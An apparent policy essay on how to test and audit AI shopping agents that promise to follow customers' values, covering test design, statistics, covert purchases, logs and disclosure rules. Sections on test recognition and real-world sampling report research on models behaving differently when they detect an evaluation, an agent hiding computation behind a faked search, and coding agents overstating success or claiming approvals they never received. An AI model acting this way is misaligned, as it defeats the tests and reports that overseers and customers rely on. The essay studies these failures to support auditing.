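The vendor starts by writing down what Ruth wants. *RealWorldShop* (2026), a benchmark for shopping assistants, requires them to separate hard constraints, soft preferences and negotiable points, and to list anything unresolved. For Ruth, the exclusion is a hard constraint, the preference for unscented products is soft, and the bottle size is negotiable. Whether she minds a listed brand with an unlisted parent company is unresolved until she answers.

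She then has to confirm the specification, and clicking "approve" isn't enough. The vendor could show her about six invented orders, such as the choice between the £2.00 and £2.30 washing-up liquids, and ask what the agent should do in each. If her answers contradict the specification, the vendor corrects it before testing.

The vendor also decides in advance how many orders to run, what counts as a violation, how many violations the agent can have and still pass, and how to treat runs that crash. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from government AI evaluators, likewise recommends defining precisely and in advance what a test measures. Without these rules, a vendor could repeat the test until a bad agent passes. An agent that breaks its rules in 1% of orders has a 5% chance of completing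 300 orders without a violation. If the vendor repeats the test twenty times and publishes the best result, the chance that this result shows no violations rises to 63%.

Some failures should disqualify an agent however good its average is. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, propose such minimum results for banks' agents and would not issue a reliability profile to an agent that failed a safety minimum. Ruth's vendor might set a minimum for replacements, since customers are least likely to look at those.

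The orders should be a random sample from real use, or from a pilot if the agent hasn't launched. They should include reorders and replacements, and any blank fields on the product pages should stay blank. Simulated customers are cheaper, but *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) warns that they are not reliable stand-ins for people in general.

Before the agent runs, two people independently look up every product it could choose and record whether the brand was on the list that day. They also write down which actions would be acceptable. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) avoided disputes over scoring by giving each shopping task exactly one best product, but household orders often have several acceptable answers. If no listed brand is within Ruth's price limit, the only acceptable action is to ask her.

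### Running the agent and scoring its actions

The agent then handles each order up to the point of payment, starting from the same memory state each time. The scorer checks what is in the basket and ignores the agent's explanation. Shimizu and colleagues had their models report on the evidence about each product, but scored only the action. In 60% of the purchases made on weak evidence, the model had flagged the evidence as missing or conflicting. Scoring the explanations would have given those models credit for flagging the problem, even though they still bought the product.

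An agent that asks about every order will never break an exclusion, so the scorer has to count unnecessary questions as well as violations. Each order can end in a compliant purchase, a violation, a justified question, an unnecessary question or no purchase.

The results should appear separately for each type of order. Suppose a test of 600 orders produces these figures:

| Type of order | Orders | Violations | Violation rate | 95% upper bound |
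|---|---|---|---|---|
| New purchases | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| Reorders | 150 | 0 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Replacements | 50 | 4 | 8% | 17% |
| All | 600 | 6 | 1% | 2.0% |

The overall rate of 1% hides a serious problem with replacements. If replacements make up a larger share of real orders than of the test, the vendor has to weight the results to match real orders, which would raise the overall rate.

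Repeating some of the orders shows whether failures are consistent. If the agent runs 50 orders ten times each and commits ten violations, it may have failed one order every time or ten orders once each. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those an agent always, sometimes or never completes. A consistent failure probably has a cause that an engineer can find, such as a brand name the software misreads.

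### Counting only what the value changed

If most shops mainly stock listed brands, an agent can do well while ignoring Ruth. To separate her influence from the shop's, the test can run each order three times with the same products and prices. Ruth states her exclusion in the first version, says nothing about animals in the second, and asks for the opposite in the third, for example by saying that she trusts only products tested on animals.

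Suppose the agent buys a listed brand in 92% of 500 orders when Ruth states the exclusion, and in 85% when she says nothing. Stating the exclusion therefore accounts for only 7 percentage points of the 92%. The comparison should use only orders where a listed brand is available within her price limit, so that the agent has no reason to stop and ask.

The reversed version checks whether the agent has understood the instruction. If it still buys listed brands 90% of the time when Ruth asks for the opposite, it is probably reacting to the mention of animal testing and not to what she wants. Some models may refuse a reversed instruction, so the scorer should count refusals separately. Nobody should reverse an instruction to exclude forced labour, but the vendor could test the same software with a harmless pair of instructions, such as to prefer local goods or to prefer imported ones.

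The test also has to vary other features independently of the value, as Ashkinaze and colleagues did in their benchmark. If every listed brand is unscented, for example, we can't tell whether the agent chose a product because it was listed or because it was unscented.

An instruction can have a large effect on an agent's choices even if the agent often fails to follow it. In an experiment with Amazon sellers, *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 Nano chose the cheapest seller 48% of the time without guidance and 70% of the time when told to prioritise price. Even with the instruction, the model did not choose the cheapest seller in 30% of cases.

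### Three stress conditions

An ordinary sample may contain few orders in which following the value is difficult. The vendor should add such orders and report their results separately.

One set of test cases makes the listed brand more expensive. The vendor can borrow a method from *A Cue's Hidden Price* (Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo, 2026), which studied sellers' claims such as "best-selling". The researchers gave one of two matched products a claim, then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. At equal prices, models chose the product with the claim at least 95% of the time under six conditions, so the claim's effect looked about equally strong in each. But the price premium that cancelled the effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. Testing Ruth's exclusion only at equal prices could hide similar differences. The vendor should try premiums such as 2%, 5%, 9%, 11% and 20%.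 Since Ruth's limit is 10%, the agent should buy the listed brand at the first three and ask her at the last two. An agent that switches to the excluded brand at 5% is giving Ruth's value less weight than she did.

The order of the products on the page also has to alternate. An agent that always picks the first product will then choose the listed brand exactly half the time, which could look like indifference between the brands.

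Some evidence suggests that agents will keep to a fixed budget. When a product cost 20% more than the customer's stated limit, Shimizu and colleagues' models bought it only 0.4% of the time. Ruth's limit is harder to apply because the agent must first find the cheapest comparable product.

In another set of orders, the vendor earns more from the excluded brand. The tester runs each order twice, with the commission first on one product and then on the other. These tests have to run in the vendor's actual systems, because ranking software may use commissions to reorder the products before the model sees them. The tester should also try two listed brands with different commissions. An agent that favours the brand with the higher commission has broken the promise about commissions, even though it has followed Ruth's exclusion.

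Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison with shops that had their own interests. Agents from five model families bought the best product for the user 79% of the time in neutral shops, but only 17% of the time when the same shops used sponsored listings, late fees and other common sales techniques. In a separate test, moving one inferior product to a sponsored slot raised its purchases from 0 to 48 out of 60. More capable models were less affected, but even GPT-5.6 Sol, which chose correctly 90% of the time in a very large neutral shop, never did so in 50 attempts when the shop used these techniques. These experiments tested the effect of the shop's incentives, and a vendor's own commissions could have a larger or smaller effect.

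For the remaining set, the tester takes products whose status is known and deletes any mention of it from their pages. For Ruth, the agent passes if it finds the brand on the list or asks her, and fails if it buys an unconfirmed product. In some orders, the tester should put the information where the agent has to look for it, because agents often decide early. When Li and colleagues showed the full price only on the product page, one model made the wrong purchase in 35 of 60 runs.

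### Four measures

| Measure | Calculation | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | Relevant orders that broke the specification, divided by all relevant orders | An agent that avoids violations by rarely buying anything |
| Coverage | Relevant orders in which the logs show that the agent applied the specification, divided by all relevant orders | Checks that gave the wrong answer |
| Effect of the value | Share of compliant purchases with the value stated, minus the share without it | A high violation rate that remains after the improvement |
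| Price paid for compliance | Average price of the compliant products bought, minus that of the cheapest comparable products | Cheaper compliant products that the agent passed over |

The last measure should be reported alongside the minimum extra cost of following the customer's value. Suppose the cheapest washing-up liquid costs £2.00, the cheapest from a listed brand costs £2.15, and the agent buys another listed brand for £2.19. Ruth pays 19p extra, which is within her limit, but following her value required only 15p. If similar overpayments recur across many orders, the tester should look at the commissions.

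### How many orders are enough

A test without violations doesn't show that the violation rate is zero. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of *n* independent orders without a violation is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *r* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) used it to warn surgeons who reported no serious complications. Some of their published series had so few patients that the true rate could have been as high as 12 in 100.

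With no violations in 300 orders, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate is about 1%. With two violations, the observed rate is 0.67%, but the upper bound is about 2.1%. The vendor could report this result, but it would not have shown that the true rate is under 1%.

Ruth's vendor has claimed that its agent breaks its rules in fewer than 1 in 200 orders. Showing this takes about 600 test orders without a violation, which is a harsh test even for a good agent. An agent that breaks its rules only once in 1,000 orders has a 55% chance of passing. If the vendor instead plans about 1,260 orders and allows up to two violations, the standard of proof stays the same and that agent's chance of passing rises to 87%.

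The common formula for a margin of error, based on √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), is unsuitable here because it gives a margin of zero when *p*, the observed violation rate, is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that the formula understates uncertainty in small tests generally, and recommends alternatives, such as the Wilson interval, that standard software can calculate.

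All these figures assume that the orders are independent. Running 30 orders ten times each does not give 300 independent tests. Neither does running 300 orders for the same five brands, because misreading one brand name could affect 60 of them. According to *evalci* (2026), accounting for repeated runs of the same item can more than triple the standard error. If it triples, 300 runs give about as precise an estimate as 33 independent ones.

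The effect of the value has a margin of error too. For 92% and 85% of 500 orders each, treated as separate samples, it is

1.96 × √(0.92 × 0.08/500 + 0.85 × 0.15/500) ≈ 0.04

So the effect is 7 percentage points, give or take about 4. Since the test used the same 500 orders both times, the vendor can reduce that margin by comparing the results order by order, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. Suppose 45 orders complied only when Ruth stated the exclusion and 10 complied only when she didn't. The difference is still 7 points, but the margin shrinks to about 3. The vendor could fairly say that its agent takes Ruth's value into account, but not that the agent follows it, because 40 of the 500 orders violated it.

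### Products whose status nobody knows

Applied to a test that finds no violations, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* implies checking how thoroughly anyone looked, as well as how many cases there were. For an agent, thoroughness depends largely on how many products the tester could classify.

Suppose the vendor makes the broader claim that its agent buys nothing tested on animals. It examines 500 purchases and finds no violations, but it can establish the status of only 300 of the products. The other 200, or 40%, come from brands that publish nothing, so the violation rate among the 500 could be anything from 0% to 40%. The vendor may claim a rate below about 1% for purchases whose status it could establish, provided it discloses the unknown 40% just as prominently. It can't extend that claim to all purchases, because brands that publish nothing may well be more likely to test on animals.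 *Missing data as data* similarly points out that a report of no burglaries means much more if it comes from 99% of a city's residents than from 10%.

More research can narrow the range. If the vendor investigates a random 50 of the 200 products and finds that 10 were tested on animals, it can estimate that 40 of the 200 were. This puts the overall violation rate at about 8%, with a plausible range of roughly 4.5% to 13%.

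Ruth's own specification avoids most of this problem, since a brand is either on the Leaping Bunny list or not. But this narrower claim is also easier to fail. If the 200 brands are missing from the list and the agent bought from them without asking, all 200 purchases are violations, even if some of the brands never test on animals.

### Refuting a claim and supporting one

A tester who wants to refute a claim of "never" doesn't need a representative sample. Hsu and colleagues point out that a single counterexample would disprove a claim that no agent on a platform can exceed its limits. For Ruth's agent, a tester could choose the 20 most awkward orders they can think of, such as a gift set containing an unlisted brand or a listed brand's discontinued name. If the agent fails five of them, the claim that it never violates her exclusion is false, but the result doesn't mean that it fails 25%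 of ordinary orders.

Those five failures would not refute a claimed failure rate below 1 in 200 either, because that claim concerns typical use. Testing a claimed rate requires a representative sample. Even a representative sample can't prove a claim of "never", because it might not include the awkward cases.

The promise that commissions never affect the choice is somewhere in between. Since the agent's choices vary from run to run, one different purchase after the commission moves could be due to chance. If the tester runs the order 50 times each way and the agent buys a product 10 times without the commission and 35 times with it, chance is not a reasonable explanation.

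### Conflicting, vague and changing values

Ruth might also want union-made products and find that no listed brand makes them. The test can check whether the agent follows her stated priority, or asks her if she hasn't stated one, but it can't determine which value should take priority. It can also check whether irrelevant details determine what the agent buys. Li and colleagues asked an agent for a light laptop with a long battery life, without ranking the two qualities. Of the laptops it had looked at, the agent bought the best one on whichever quality was mentioned first in 45 of 50 runs, and in 41 of 50 when they reversed the order. A vendor can swap the order of Ruth's values in the same way and count how many purchases change.

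For a vague value such as treating people fairly, the tester can start with cases that almost everyone would judge alike, such as a factory that a court has found to be using forced labour. The tester can then give the agent companies with the same labour record but different names, and check that the agent treats them alike. The paired design can also show that the value changes purchases, even without agreement on exactly which purchases are fair. The tester should report borderline cases separately, without a violation rate.

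Customers also change their minds. The tester should score each order against the specification in force at the time, then change the specification and see whether the next order reflects the change. The tester should check reorders especially, because an agent may repeat an old purchase without rereading the rules. Asking Ruth some of the same questions again two weeks later shows how precise the test can be. If she contradicts herself in 10% of cases, the tester can't use her answers to show that an agent disagrees with her 2% of the time.

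Ruth's approval of a purchase doesn't prove that it followed her values. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a study in which people set standing rules for a simulated agent. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they often approved actions beyond the assigned task. People had approved 133 of the 148 such actions that the agent carried out. So a test should report approved exceptions separately and check that the agent's question included the relevant fact. For example, "Buy this detergent for £3?" leaves out that the brand isn't on Ruth's list.

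### When scorers make mistakes

People agree much more readily on facts than on judgments. In Shimizu and colleagues' study, raters judging how far an agent should go without asking reached an agreement score of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Yan's study, three people classifying software tools by type of action reached 0.88. The two tasks differ in other ways, but the gap is a good reason to ask scorers whether a brand was on the list on 3 August rather than whether the agent respected Ruth's values.

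If a judgment is unavoidable, the vendor can publish the assessors' disagreement instead of settling it by majority vote. If the two assessors who disagreed about 20 of Ruth's 100 purchases agreed that another 4 were unfair, the violation rate would be between 4% and 24%, depending on whose standard applies. Ruth could narrow this range by classifying the products herself, preferably before she learns which ones the agent bought.

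AI scorers are cheap enough to check every order, but their errors can overwhelm a low violation rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting for these errors with a set of cases that people have also scored. Suppose an AI scorer flags 4% of orders, and the human checks show that it catches 80% of real violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant orders. The corrected violation rate is

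(4% − 2%) / (80% − 2%) ≈ 2.6%

The corrected rate depends heavily on how often the scorer raises false alarms. If it wrongly flags 1% of compliant orders, the corrected rate is 3.8%, and if it wrongly flags 3%, the corrected rate is 1.3%. Measuring a false-alarm rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 compliant orders that people have checked. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, about 200 human-scored cases were enough for an interval narrower than 10 points, but that is far too wide to support a claim of 1 in 200. The human scores also have to be accurate, because their errors carry over into the correction, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains.

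When violations are rare, the AI scorer is probably better used as a filter. Suppose it flags 40 of 1,000 orders. People check all 40 and find 21 real violations, then check a random 300 of the other 960 and find none. By the rule of three, at most about 1% of those 960 are violations, or roughly ten orders. The violation rate for all 1,000 orders is therefore between 2.1% and about 3.1%, and people checked only 340 of them.

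## Checking what customers actually get

Even a careful test covers only the agent the vendor tested, under test conditions, and customers may get something different. Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that did well in official tests and badly in use.

### Volkswagen's "clean diesel"

According to the FTC, Volkswagen sold or leased more than 550,000 diesel cars in the US between late 2008 and late 2015 on false claims that they were clean. Consumer Reports' *FTC charges Volkswagen with false advertising* quotes one advertisement that said the diesel Jetta cut emissions of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs, "by up to 90 percent". Volkswagen aimed much of the campaign at environmentally conscious buyers and charged them a premium.

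In the official laboratory test, the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected the test, partly because the steering wheel hardly moved, and switched the pollution controls fully on. It turned them down when the car was on the road.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid West Virginia University to measure emissions from three diesel cars, two Volkswagens and a BMW, on the road. The team fitted the cars with portable equipment, drove them on set routes in California, and took one on a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres (ICCT, *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S.*). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reports that one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed and the other 5 to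 20 times. The BMW met the standard on most routes, so the problem wasn't inherent in diesel engines. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who ran the study, put its budget at about $69,000.

Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory did not prove that anyone had cheated. Carder said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that road emissions three or four times the laboratory figure would not be surprising. For a later study of other diesel vehicles, the university put a vehicle on rollers and simulated the route it had driven on the road, which helps to separate the effects of the route and the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year after the first study. According to facts the company later agreed with American prosecutors, an employee defied supervisors in August 2015 and told California's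 regulator about the software. Volkswagen admitted it to the government in September.

The FTC sued Volkswagen over the advertising in 2016. According to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *FTC hits Volkswagen Group with lawsuit for clean diesel ads*, the agency argued that Volkswagen had not told buyers about the software, that it had supplied dealers with deceptive advertisements, and that buyers had received a substantially different car from the one they thought they were getting. Volkswagen settled and eventually repaid American buyers more than $9.5 billion.

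Before the scandal, a European Commission working group was already preparing to add road tests to the approval process (ICCT, 2014), and the EU introduced them from 2017. At first a car could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, since traffic, weather and hills vary. A regulator that checked agents in real use might need a similar allowance, but it should publish the figure and reduce it over time, as the EU did.

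### AI models can often recognise a test

AI models can often tell a test from real use, according to recent research. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI showed GPT-5.2 the records of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of runs from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The model seemed to recognize most of the tests by their format, since many looked like exam questions.

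*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) put a similar question to 12 models in September. Given one record from a test and one from real use, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each closed developer's newest model did best among its own models. These scores are probably upper limits, because the researchers asked the models directly, and a model buying detergent may never consider whether it is being tested.

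Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the agent does, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a line in its instructions mentioned a benchmark of agent behaviour. The previous version's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the result very tentative.

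In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. They compared six models on long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, restriction or obstacle, and all six did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose and telling it an incorrect one shifted its results substantially in opposite directions.

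So a vendor's test can make an agent look worse than it is as well as better, and a gap between test results and what customers get need not be deliberate. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise the laboratory, but a model may react to signs that it is being tested without anyone having intended it. A dishonest vendor could still copy Volkswagen by treating auditors' accounts better than other customers' accounts, and the auditor would see the same gap in the results.

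None of these experiments involved shopping, so we don't know how large any gap would be in an agent like Ruth's. An auditor could measure it much as the university did with its rollers. Suppose the agent breaks her exclusion in 2 of 400 test orders (0.5%) and in 8 of 100 live ones. The auditor then reruns the 100 live orders in the test environment. If there are about 8 violations again, the original test orders were too easy. If there are none, something about the live setting changes the agent's behavior, and the vendor has to explain the difference.

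Vendors can also make their tests more realistic. Williams and colleagues took real conversations, with identifying details removed, and had a model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.1% of the resulting conversations as tests, about the same as for real use. But realistic conversations were not enough to predict every failure. In what the researchers call "calculator hacking", a model uses its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. They predicted this in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but it occurred in 35.2. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between the software they tested with and the software customers used. An agent that reports a brand check it never made would be a similar failure, so a vendor shouldn't rely on a simulation alone to rule it out.

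### How the product changes after the test

A diesel car's design stays fairly stable after it leaves the factory, but the agent Ruth uses in December may be very different from the one the vendor tested in July. The vendor may have switched to a newer model, told the agent to finish orders faster, connected it to another supermarket or signed an advertising deal with a detergent brand. If the vendor rents its model from another company, that company may change the model without the vendor's knowledge, unless the contract fixes the version.

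Behaviour can also drift while the model stays the same. Williams and colleagues tracked the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and found that they typically varied more during the life of one model than they changed from one model to the next. Some of this variation may reflect updates OpenAI made to the model's instructions. Either way, a vendor that retested only when it changed models would miss much of this variation.

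Regulators could specify which changes void earlier evidence, meaning that the vendor has to retest before it repeats the claim about the new version. The following rules are a proposal:

| Change | Evidence it should void |
|---|---|
| New or updated model | All of it |
| Rewritten instructions | All of it, unless the change cannot affect purchases, such as a new greeting |
| New shop or tool | Results for orders that use it |
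| New commission or advertising deal | The promise that commissions never affect the choice |
| New data supplier | Results for every value that depends on the data |
| New version of the outside list | None, if the agent consults the current list for each order |
| No known change | All of it after a fixed period, such as six months |

Vendors would object to the cost of retesting, particularly for instructions, which some rewrite every week. At the earlier price of £1 per order checked, repeating a 1,000-order test weekly would cost £52,000 a year. A vendor could reduce this to £12,000 by grouping its changes into one release a month. It could also run a smaller test for minor changes, though that would support only a weaker claim, or keep customers on the tested version until the new one passes.

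### Buying through ordinary accounts

Regulators send people into shops to check whether the shops sell alcohol to children, and American government auditors tested the ENERGY STAR label by submitting fake products for certification. An auditor of agents could similarly open ordinary customer accounts, enter Ruth's exclusion and check what arrives. These purchases would test the deployed product with its current model, shops and commissions, and the vendor would not know which orders were tests.

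The method is affordable. If an order costs £15 with delivery, 600 orders cost £9,000 plus staff time, and the auditor can return or donate much of the shopping. The auditor could also test whether the exclusion changes anything by comparing pairs of accounts that differ only in that exclusion.

The auditor sees only what the agent bought, not whether it consulted the list or which products it rejected. New accounts have no order history, so the auditor can learn little from them about reorders or about an agent that relies on months of stored memory. Volunteers who already use the agent could fill this gap by sending the auditor their specifications and receipts. The vendor might also recognise the auditor's accounts if they all order the same 20 awkward products, so most of the orders should be ordinary.

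### Sampling real decisions

Logs of real orders show what the agent did leading up to a purchase. Zhang at Transluce, which researches AI behaviour, examined similar records from AI systems that write software. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions and found severe cases of overstated success in around 2%. Some agents claimed approval from a reviewer that had not given it, and users who read only the agent's summary would have had no reason to complain.

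The main costs are storage and reviewers' time. The main weakness is that customers who agree to share their logs may differ from those who don't. Suppose 60% of customers agree, and the agent breaks their specifications in 0.5% of orders. For the other 40%, whose values are less common, it does so in 2% of orders. The auditor would report 0.5%, less than half the true rate of 1.1%. The study by Williams and colleagues had a similar limitation, because its 1.3 million conversations came only from people who let OpenAI use their data, and excluded business customers.

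Sampling also misses rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million orders, a sample of 1 million has about a 10% chance of including one. The auditor should choose the sample, since a vendor that picks the logs can leave out the embarrassing ones.

### Tying each purchase to a version

A log is much more useful if it records which agent made the purchase and which rules it had. Each entry could hold the model version, the instructions, the customer's specification at the time, the database queries, the products considered and any commission on each. Suppose Ruth adds her exclusion on 1 August and the agent buys an unlisted detergent on 12 August. The entry might show that the agent had loaded her July specification. The vendor can then search for all other orders placed using an outdated specification, fix the fault and tell the affected customers.

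Storing this costs little, though someone has to build the system. An auditor can also compare the versions in the log with the version in the vendor's test report to see whether the evidence covers what customers used. But the records come from the vendor, which could alter them after a complaint. To address this suspicion, the vendor could send the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's log, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited an entry. That wouldn't help if the log was false from the start, so the auditor still needs to make covert purchases and check the results against the log.

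### Signed purchase authorisations

Payment companies are building records of their own, because a bank needs to know whether a customer authorised an agent's purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in 2025, is an open standard under development at the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure login. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two ways to buy. If the customer is present, the shop signs the final basket, and the customer sees it on a screen that no language model controls and signs to authorise the purchase. If the customer is absent, they sign limits beforehand, the agent signs the basket, and the shop's ordinary software rejects the order if it exceeds those limits.

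This is the kind of control outside the model that a claim of "never" requires, but it covers few values so far. AP2's *Checkout Mandate* defines only two limits on what the agent may buy: lists of permitted shops and permitted product codes. The *Payment Mandate* adds limits on matters such as price, total budget and payment method. Ruth can't sign "nothing tested on animals", but she could sign a list of 40 cleaning products from Leaping Bunny brands, and the agent could then buy nothing else. However, the agent assembles the list, so if it has misidentified a brand, her signature would authorise the mistake. The protocol also recommends that authorisations expire as soon as the task allows, so she might have to approve lists often and would probably stop reading them.

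Developers can add new kinds of limit if they supply a procedure for checking them, so they could add one for brands on the current Leaping Bunny list. EMVCo, the technical body behind chip-card standards, is drafting a related framework for card payments. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), the draft would let companies involved in a payment both register and retrieve what the customer authorised, before and after the purchase.

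A signed authorisation proves that the agent had permission, which is useful in a dispute, but permission is a low standard. An agent with valid signatures for every purchase can still choose the more expensive of two permitted products every time because it pays a commission. Shops also have to adopt the system, and they have little reason to reject a sale over a customer's values unless the protocol requires it.

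### Complaints and whistleblowers

Complaints cost a regulator little to collect and can reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But few customers can spot a broken exclusion. Five complaints could mean 250 wrong purchases, if one in 50 leads to a complaint, or they could all come from one customer who reads labels carefully. So complaints are better for deciding where to look than for estimating a violation rate.

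Staff know much more than outsiders. The Volkswagen employee explained in one meeting what outsiders had been trying to work out since the road tests, and Vanguard's staff had known about the gaps in the screening before the fund launched. An engineer at an AI company might know that commission data reaches the ranking software, while a covert buyer would need hundreds of orders to detect this. But regulators can't schedule such disclosures, and people who make them risk their careers. Some will be mistaken or hold a grudge, so a regulator should treat a tip as a reason to demand the logs.

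### Customers' privacy

Most of these checks need data that customers would rather keep private. A rule against pork and alcohol suggests a religion, and a boycott suggests a political opinion. EU data protection law gives both kinds of information special protection. Removing names may not be enough to hide who customers are, because very few people in a small town will want groceries that are halal, gluten-free and union-made. OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't see evidence from real use because conversations are private. A vendor could refuse an audit for the same reason, either sincerely or as an excuse.

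The conflict is more serious for some values than for others. For Ruth's exclusion, ordinary software running on the vendor's own systems can compare every purchase with the Leaping Bunny list and give the auditor only the totals. The auditor has to inspect the software, but nobody has to read Ruth's orders. To check a vaguer value such as fairness, a person has to read the case.

Even then, the auditor needs very little customer data. If a vendor has 100,000 customers and the auditor checks 600 orders, each from a different customer, the audit involves 0.6% of customers. The auditor can work on the vendor's computers and take away only counts. For each order, the auditor can see the product and the relevant rule without seeing the customer's name, address or other items in the basket. To avoid keeping everyone's history, the vendor could have software select one order in 100 at random, store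 its full record for the auditor and delete the details of the others after a short period. The selection has to happen after the purchase, so that the agent can't treat selected orders differently.

Testing with invented customers avoids the privacy problem, but the agent may again recognise that it is being tested. Using data that people have volunteered for publication is a compromise. Williams and colleagues repeated their predictions with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and missed the true rates by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data. That is accurate enough to find large problems, but not to confirm a rate of 1 in 200. Their comparison covered chat, and they don't assume the result would hold for agents that take actions.

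## Making vendors publish what they promise and how it performs

An audit cannot help Ruth choose between agents if only the auditor and the vendor see the results. Disclosure rules require sellers to publish this information so that buyers can compare products and regulators can hold sellers to their claims.

Regulators can use a published promise even if no customer ever reads it. In 1998 the FTC accused GeoCities, which hosted personal websites, of passing on members' details after promising not to. The US had no general privacy law, but the FTC enforced the company's own promise under the ban on deception. But companies can avoid such cases by promising less, so a disclosure rule has to specify what sellers must cover.

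### How the EU's disclosures became grades

Since March 2021, the EU's Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has required managers of investment products to publish what they promise and how the products perform against it. According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2025), Article 8 requires managers of products that promote environmental or social characteristics to show how the products meet them. Article 9 requires managers of products with sustainable investment as their objective to show how the products attain it. Managers decide for themselves which article applies.

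Sellers and investors treated Articles 8 and 9 as grades, though the EU did not design either as a mark of quality. The research institute IEEFA describes how these self-chosen designations became shorthand for how sustainable a fund was. By June 2024, Article 8 covered 57.6% of EU funds and Article 9 another 3.4%. An Article 8 fund might exclude a few industries or build its whole strategy around the climate, so investors could learn very little from the "grade".

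A fund's grade could also change while its holdings stayed the same. The Commission had said that Article 9 funds should hold only sustainable investments, apart from items such as cash. In the last three months of 2022, shortly before more detailed reporting rules took effect, managers moved about 300 funds with some €175 billion in assets from Article 9 to Article 8. They did not have to sell any holdings to do this, so an investor who had picked a fund for its Article 9 status could find it downgraded with the same investments inside.

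On 19 November 2026, the European Parliament and the Council agreed to replace this system. Renew Europe's *Green finance reform* (2026), a press release from the political group that led Parliament's negotiations, concedes that the market had more use for a definition of a sustainable product than for long reports. Sustainability Online's *EU reaches agreement on new sustainability disclosure rules for financial products* (2026) lists three new categories. "Sustainable" products contribute to sustainability goals, "transition" products invest in companies or projects on a credible path towards them, and "ESG basics" covers other products that consider environmental, social and governance (ESG) factors. Haberler's *AB, finansal ürünler için üç sürdürülebilirlik kategorisinde anlaştı* (2026) reports that at least 70% of a product's investments must fit its strategy and that the rules will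 apply two years after official publication, probably in 2029.

The reform also cuts client documents to two pages. A seller that uses the sustainability disclosures for a product that doesn't meet the criteria will have to state that it doesn't meet them. A similar disclaimer would suit agents that let customers record their values but have never passed a test of following them.

The 70% threshold would suit them less well. It measures the share of a portfolio that supports a strategy, and an agent held to the same standard could break Ruth's exclusion in 30% of relevant orders. The reform has separate criteria for exclusions.

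### Minimum standards for names and claims

Most investors see a fund's name before any disclosure, and a green name is worth money. ESMA's *Fund names* (2025), a study by the EU's financial markets regulator, examined what happened when managers added ESG terms to existing funds. As A&O Shearman summarises the results, new money flowed in, especially in the following quarter, and environmental terms had the largest effect. The EU, UK and US have each set standards for such words:

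| Rule | What it covers | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on fund names, in force for all funds since May 2025 | Terms such as "ESG", "sustainable" and "transition" | 80% of investments must match the name, and certain companies are off limits |
| UK investment labels, 2024 | Four official labels for funds with sustainability goals | 70% of assets must serve the stated goal |
| UK anti-greenwashing rule, 2024 | Sustainability claims by any firm that the financial regulator authorises | Claims must be fair, clear, not misleading and true to the product |
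| US names rule, amended in 2023 | Names that suggest a focus, including an ESG focus | 80% of assets must match the name |

The UK's anti-greenwashing rule sets no percentage threshold, but it covers firms that avoid the official labels and make the same claim in other words. The US rule lets each fund define the terms in its name, as long as the definitions match plain English or established industry use. In 2025 the SEC postponed the deadline for larger fund groups from December 2025 to June 2026.

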